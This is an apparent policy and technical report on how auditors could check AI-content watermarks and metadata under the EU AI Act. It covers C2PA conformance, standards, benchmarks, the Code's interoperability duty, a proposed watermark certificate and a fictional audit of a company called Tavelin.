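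A few generative systems may face both the high-risk rules and the transparency duties. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, discuss automated fact-checking tools, which might count as high-risk because of their influence on elections. A tool that only advises journalists might face little beyond the transparency duties. No guidance or court ruling settles whether such tools are high-risk. The high-risk assessment covers matters such as technical documentation and human oversight, so a tool could pass it with a poor watermark.

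A European standard for marking might help providers less than they hope. The presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems and general-purpose models and doesn't mention the marking duty. A marking standard would still matter, because Article 50(2) refers to technical standards as a reflection of the state of the art. It would also give laboratories a common test method. Today, a laboratory seeking accreditation to test text watermarks would have to develop and defend its own.

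### C2PA's conformance programme

Signed metadata is the only kind of mark with a working approval scheme. C2PA runs a conformance programme for generator products, which write the credentials; validator products, which check them; and certification authorities, which issue signers' certificates. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, says the programme opened in June 2025. Before that, C2PA kept an unofficial list of trusted certificates (C2PA, 2025).

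The *C2PA conformance program* guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, says that a company applies by signing a legal agreement, submitting evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answering questions from the programme's staff. If C2PA accepts the product, it appears on a public list of conforming products, and the company can then obtain a signing certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. According to the group's *Trust lists*, conforming checking software must consult the trust list when it decides whether a credential came from a valid signer.

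An auditor can look up a provider's product on the public list in a few minutes, but should treat the entry as modest evidence. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes of a talk to a group that works on digital trust, reports that applicants in the first phase had only to state that they met the specification, because audits were too complex for a quick launch. The programme started with two levels of assurance, so the auditor should record which level a product reached.

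The programme tests whether software handles credentials correctly and securely. It doesn't cover watermarks, or test whether a service adds a credential to every picture or a phone app deletes it on export. A listed product could therefore have a marking rate of 60%. The Code calls on signatories to adopt established metadata standards but names neither C2PA nor its list, so an unlisted product isn't automatically in breach. However, conforming software won't recognise an unlisted signer's certificate, and people who check the file may see a warning instead of a clear result.

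### International and European standards

C2PA's specification is also going through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members vote on drafts before publication. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* (2025), a 165-page draft, describes how software creates, signs and checks a manifest. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records a "no" from this professional association for information science, which thought the technical details were fine but wanted someone to check the versions of the other standards that the draft cites.

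ISO's *JPEG Trust* (2025), already published but due for revision, sets out a wider framework for recording the origin and integrity of media. An earlier draft includes formats for "trust profiles", which list the conditions a file should meet, and for reports on the result. A regulator could in principle write a profile for AI marking that requires a valid signature and the value that marks media as AI-generated. Every laboratory using the profile would then run the same check. The framework doesn't supply a pass mark, so the regulator would have to decide which conditions matter.

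Far fewer standards exist for watermarks. Schmitt and colleagues reported in March 2026 that standards bodies were still working on the relevant harmonised standards, and that the closest finished standards covered only related topics. The Code, published three months later, likewise states that only signed metadata has usable interoperability standards, and that watermarks still need them for the technology and the interfaces to detectors.

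| Standard | What it covers | What an audit of marks would still need |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/DIS 22144 (draft) | Writing, signing and checking Content Credentials | A test of watermarks, and of how often the provider adds the credentials |
| ISO/IEC 21617-1 (JPEG Trust) | A framework for checking the origin and integrity of media | Conditions that define an adequate AI mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Any test of the output |
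| ISO/IEC 24028 | The trustworthiness of AI systems in general | A way to design or verify a mark |
| ISO/IEC 24027 | Methods for measuring bias | A detector's error rates in each language |
| ETSI EN 301 549 | Access to digital products for people with disabilities | Evidence that the detector gives the right answer |

The last row lists the only harmonised European standard that the Code recommends to providers by name. An auditor can use it to test whether a blind person can operate the page where people check files. The result matters legally because Article 50 requires accessible information, but it doesn't show how reliably the detector finds marks.

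The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration brings together ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. C2PA and a Chinese state research academy also take part. The group looks for gaps between standards and encourages others to fill them, so its work may eventually lead to a watermark test, but it doesn't provide one now. The Chinese standards don't provide one either. The mandatory standard specifies a metadata field, and the trade-association standard is for assessing how a company manages its labels.

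### Benchmarks, toolkits and the AI Office

Researchers have built shared tests for watermarking methods. Souverain singles out MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit from 2024 that runs several text watermarks with the same code, so a user can compare how easily a detector finds each mark, how well the mark survives attacks and how much it affects the text. MarkLLM covers some watermark families but not metadata, logging or fingerprinting, so it can't compare a watermark with the other techniques that the AI Act mentions. Abud and colleagues provide a similar comparison of 32 image watermarks.

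These tools can measure methods that researchers run themselves, but not the watermark in ChatGPT or Gemini without the company's key. A regulator could get around this by setting the same test material for every provider and letting each run its own detector on it. The material would include prompts, unmarked texts and pictures, and a list of alterations and how severe each should be. An official would watch the run and keep the results.

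A provider that knew all the test material in advance could tune its detector to it, so the regulator would have to hold some of it back and replace it from time to time. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to help create public benchmarks and reference datasets and to take part in organised attacks on each other's marks.

The AI Office hasn't endorsed a benchmark. It commissioned expert studies on the state of the art while the Code was in preparation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The European Commission's study of text marking helps in judging what is feasible, but it doesn't give auditors a procedure they can repeat. The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September 2026 to share practices and advance the state of the art, but its page on the Code, updated on 18 November, still described the launch as upcoming.

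The Code also mentions a possible EU repository of recognised standards and technologies that the AI Office and the AI Board have found compliant. A list like that would help small companies most. A start-up with six employees can't run a serious test programme, but it could choose an approved watermark and would then only have to show that it had installed it properly.

### The interoperability duty of February 2027

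Interoperability is the one quality for which the Code sets a date. Measure 3.4 already requires signatories to use established standards for metadata and to publish instructions for reaching the detectors of their other marks. By 2 February 2027, they must also connect their detectors in at least one of these ways:

- **A common access method.** Software sends an item to the relevant companies' detectors in a standard format and can interpret the answers.
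- **A signpost.** The content carries a signal that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A group of signatories runs one service for all their marks and lets any other signatory join, including small firms.
- **Another solution** that connects detectors comparably well.

Whichever they choose must not weaken other watermarks in the content, and it needs safeguards against misuse.

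Signposts would save a lot of computing. A news site that checked 10,000 pictures a day against 100 separate detectors would have to send a million queries without signposts, but only 10,000 if every picture had one. Under the Code, companies that use a common access method are therefore to read an available signpost before they send queries elsewhere.

But if an edit destroys the signpost and leaves the watermark intact, software that relies on signposts won't query the right detector. An auditor can test for this by sending marked pictures from several companies, along with unmarked ones, through the shared route and counting how often the answer names the correct company. The auditor then repeats the test after moderate compression and cropping. If a company's own detector finds 95% of the altered pictures but the shared route finds only 60%, the route is causing the additional misses.

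Delbianco and colleagues warn that connecting detectors through a common interface doesn't make one provider's scores equivalent to another's. A "watermark found" result from a detector set to a 5% false positive rate is weaker evidence than the same result from one set to 0.1%, even though a shared page may show them side by side.

### Two attempts to match the law to the techniques

Souverain's 2025 paper on text watermarks translates the four legal qualities into things researchers measure. "Reliable" becomes how well a detector finds the mark. "Robust" becomes resistance to both removal and forgery. "Effective" becomes the quality of the model's text and the ease and cost of adding the watermark. "Interoperable" has no established measure, so Souverain proposes three lines of research: comparing all marking techniques on the same tests, testing them in everyday use, and studying how they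 can share information.

On this basis, Souverain finds that no type of text watermark yet satisfies all four qualities. Hidden characters and substituted words hardly affect text quality but are easy to remove. More careful substitutions are harder to remove but take more computing. For watermarks that change the model's word probabilities, the provider has to trade resistance to forgery against resistance to rewording when choosing the seed window.

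IPTC also concludes, about marking technology in general, that no current solution meets all four criteria. The law requires marking to meet those criteria only as far as feasible, and the Code combines techniques because a single one usually falls short, so an auditor shouldn't treat this conclusion as a finding against any provider. Souverain's comparison left out interoperability for lack of evidence, so its result partly reflects a missing test.

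Souverain's reading of "effective" differs from the later one in the Code's Measure 3.1, under which a solution is effective when people can access and understand the detector's results. The Code sets no numerical metric for this and calls for an assessment with users. An auditor who followed Souverain's scheme would spend time on text quality, which the Code doesn't include under effectiveness, and might never check the page where the public reads the result.

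Schmitt and colleagues, writing in March 2026, look at systems in use instead of watermarking methods. They describe three gaps between Article 50(2) and current technology:

1. No marking format works across platforms for content in which human and AI contributions alternate.
2. The law demands reliability from models whose output varies from one run to the next.
3. Nobody has explained how to adapt the information to readers with different levels of expertise.

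Their example of the first gap is a newsroom where an AI tool drafts a verdict on a politician's claim from several sources and a journalist rewrites it. The rewriting may destroy the text watermark, and common metadata formats cannot record which source supported which sentence and how strongly. Despite this gap, an auditor can audit the tool itself by collecting the verdict before the journalist edits it.

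The second gap looks smaller because reliability under the Code concerns the detector, not whether a model's statements are correct. Varying answers make correctness hard to guarantee, but an auditor can measure a detector's error rates over hundreds of answers that all differ. Part of the third gap arises because Schmitt and colleagues take Article 50(2) to require a label for people as well as a machine-readable mark, while the Commission's Guidelines require only the machine-readable mark from providers. The Code does require detection results that ordinary people can understand, and suggests more detailed results for those who want them.

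Schmitt and colleagues also raise a problem that few others discuss. Companies train AI models on synthetic data, and a model may learn the watermark in that data as if it were a feature of the world. They suggest supplying a marked version of the data for people and an unmarked one for training. The Guidelines, published four months later, exclude some material that people never see, so a dataset used only for training may not need marks. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a dataset that the company also publishes for people to browse.

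### A certificate for a text watermark

Schmitt and colleagues call for measurable criteria, and Delbianco and colleagues have worked out what these could look like for text. They propose that a provider issue a certificate before release and attach a signed report to every detection result. The certificate would have no official status and create no presumption that the provider complies.

The provider first fixes the exact versions of the model, the software that selects its words, and the detector, as well as the period in which it will use a given key. It then chooses the kinds of text to cover, the alterations to test and the results it would accept. It runs the tests only after that, on data it has not used to develop or calibrate the detector. The certificate must include the failures. If the provider later changes the model or the detector substantially, it must issue a new version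 of the certificate.

| Part of the certificate | What the provider states | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Versions of the model, tokenizer and detector, and the key period | A result for one version may not hold for the next |
| Population | Languages, subjects, text lengths, entropy and exclusions | It shows where the error rates apply |
| Labels | How the provider knows which test texts carry the mark | Generation records are better evidence than another detector's opinion |
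| Quality | Blind comparisons, task scores, variety and speed | It shows what a stronger mark would cost |
| Robustness | Both error rates and inconclusive answers after each alteration | It replaces the bare word "robust" |
| Calibration | Error limits, number of examples and expiry date | It lets someone recalculate the threshold |
| Access and security | Who can query the detector, who holds the keys, and results of forgery tests | It covers risks that accuracy figures miss |
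| Monitoring | Signs of drift, review dates and corrections | It keeps the certificate current |

For robustness, Delbianco and colleagues want two separate measures of how much an alteration changes a text. One is the number of token edits divided by the length of the longer version, and the other is the difference in meaning as estimated by a language model. Neither is enough alone. A paraphrase changes most of the words but little of the meaning. Deleting "not" from a 500-token contract changes 0.2% of the tokens but may reverse a clause, and the language model can miss the reversal too.

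They also express the strength of a watermark in bits of evidence:

Bits = log₂(probability of this score if the text is marked / probability of this score if it is not)

Each extra bit doubles the ratio. For *n* tokens, a watermark that raises the average score by *ε*, a share *d* of tokens replaced at random and a seed window of *h* tokens, the expected evidence is approximately:

Bits ≈ 2 × *n* × *ε*² × (1 − *d*)^(2(*h* + 1)) / 0.693

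With *ε* = 0.095 and a four-token window, the figures are:

| Text length | Bits before editing | Bits after replacing 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 400 tokens | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,600 tokens | 42 | 14.5 |

A typical unedited text of 200 tokens is about 37 times as consistent with being marked as with being unmarked. After light editing, the ratio is only about 3.5. An auditor can use this ratio to compare two watermarks whose raw scores use different scales, but needs access to the provider's own score data to do so.

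To the signed detection result that the Code already requires, Delbianco and colleagues would add:

- the versions of the watermark and the calibration data, and the key period
- the length of the text and whether it falls within the certified conditions
- the raw score, the two calculated error probabilities and their limits
- the conclusion in words: supported, not supported or inconclusive
- any warnings, and a link to the certificate.

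These additions would make a result much easier to dispute. For example, a student whose essay was flagged could show that the detector had never been calibrated for Hungarian. But publishing the scores would help forgers, so it is sensible to give the public a short report and reserve the full one for auditors and people who contest a result through a supervised procedure.

The idea of fixing the conditions before testing doesn't depend on the statistics in the simulation, and a regulator could ask for it now.

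### Evidence for each legal quality

For each of the four qualities, Delbianco and colleagues list the evidence a provider could offer and the questions it would leave unanswered. The table below extends their idea to images and audio, uses the Code's meaning of "effective", and adds who can do the work.

| Quality | Evidence that would count | Who can produce it | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
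| Effective | Marking rate for each route by which outputs leave the system; a study of whether people understand the detector's answers | The authority, from ordinary accounts; a university or the provider can run the study | That untested routes are marked, or that marks last |
| Reliable | True-positive and false-positive rates by language, length and subject, on fresh material | The provider; an auditor with detector access and matched outputs can repeat it | Whether one disputed item carries the mark, or how the next model version will perform |
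| Robust | Both rates after each named alteration; results of removal and forgery attempts | Anyone with detector access for everyday changes; the provider or hired experts for attacks | Resistance to attacks that nobody tried |
| Interoperable | Metadata that open software can read; correct answers through the shared route for several companies' marks | Anyone for metadata; the authority or a group of signatories for the route | That the detectors are accurate, or that their scores mean the same thing |

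The rows on reliability and robustness depend most on the provider, which is usually the only source of matched outputs for text.

### One provider, from test to finding

Tavelin is a fictional Austrian company with an app that writes essays and makes pictures. It uses another company's model and has signed the Code. Suppose the Austrian authority audits it in March 2027.

To test whether the marking is **effective**, the auditors save 150 pictures from the website and 150 through the phone app's share button. All 300 have a watermark, but only the 150 from the website have signed metadata. The auditors also show the detector's result page to 40 people, and 11 of them take "no mark found" to mean that a person made the item. The wording needs to change, because signatories promise results that people can easily understand.

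**Reliable.** Tavelin reports in its file that its detector finds the watermark in 83% of marked English passages of 300 tokens, with a 1% false-positive rate, but gives no figures for other languages. At the authority's request, Tavelin generates 500 Polish passages with the watermark and 500 without. The detector flags 260 of the marked passages (52%) and 5 of the unmarked ones (1%). It also flags 255 of 500 Polish replies (51%) that the auditors collected from ordinary accounts. Correcting for missed marks and false positives gives an estimated marking rate of (51 − 1)/(52 − 1), or 98%, with a plausible range from about 86% upwards. Tavelin is therefore marking its Polish text, but the mark is weak.

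On robustness, the file states that essays of 2,000 tokens remain detectable 95% of the time after random replacement of 26% of their tokens. Tavelin took this figure from the model's supplier. When the auditors replace 26% of the tokens in 200 marked essays, the detector flags only 66 of them, or 33%. The supplier had apparently assumed that the detector could ignore damaged passages. With this watermark, the real limit for 95% detection is about 14% replacement. The lower limit isn't a breach in itself, since it may be as good as the method allows. Tavelin may rely on a supplier's tests, but it remains responsible for the 26% claim.

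**Interoperable.** Tavelin has joined a shared detector. When the auditors submit 20 marked pictures from each of five companies and 100 unmarked ones, the detector identifies the right company for 98 of the marked pictures and flags none of the unmarked ones. Tavelin has left out its text detector, arguing that only verified experts may use it. The Code lets a company restrict who uses such a detector, but that doesn't obviously excuse the company from connecting it to the shared detector for those experts.

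The missing metadata is the clearest fault because it affects every picture from one route, anyone can verify it with open software, and Tavelin promised two layers. Tavelin could answer that the pictures still have a watermark and that Article 50(2) accepts a single technique. It would then have to prove that its watermark alone meets all four qualities, although the Code it signed describes this as beyond the current state of the art for pictures. The authority can reasonably record a missed commitment and strong evidence of a breach, and require Tavelin to repair the share button.

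The authority would also tell Tavelin to correct the robustness claim and the result page, and to connect its text detector. It can't yet reach a finding on the Polish text because no standard sets a minimum detection rate, though 52% is poor compared with 83% for English. The authority would ask Tavelin to test a stronger setting on Polish and report the effect on quality. If detection rose to 75% with no measurable loss in quality, Tavelin would have little excuse for keeping the weaker mark.
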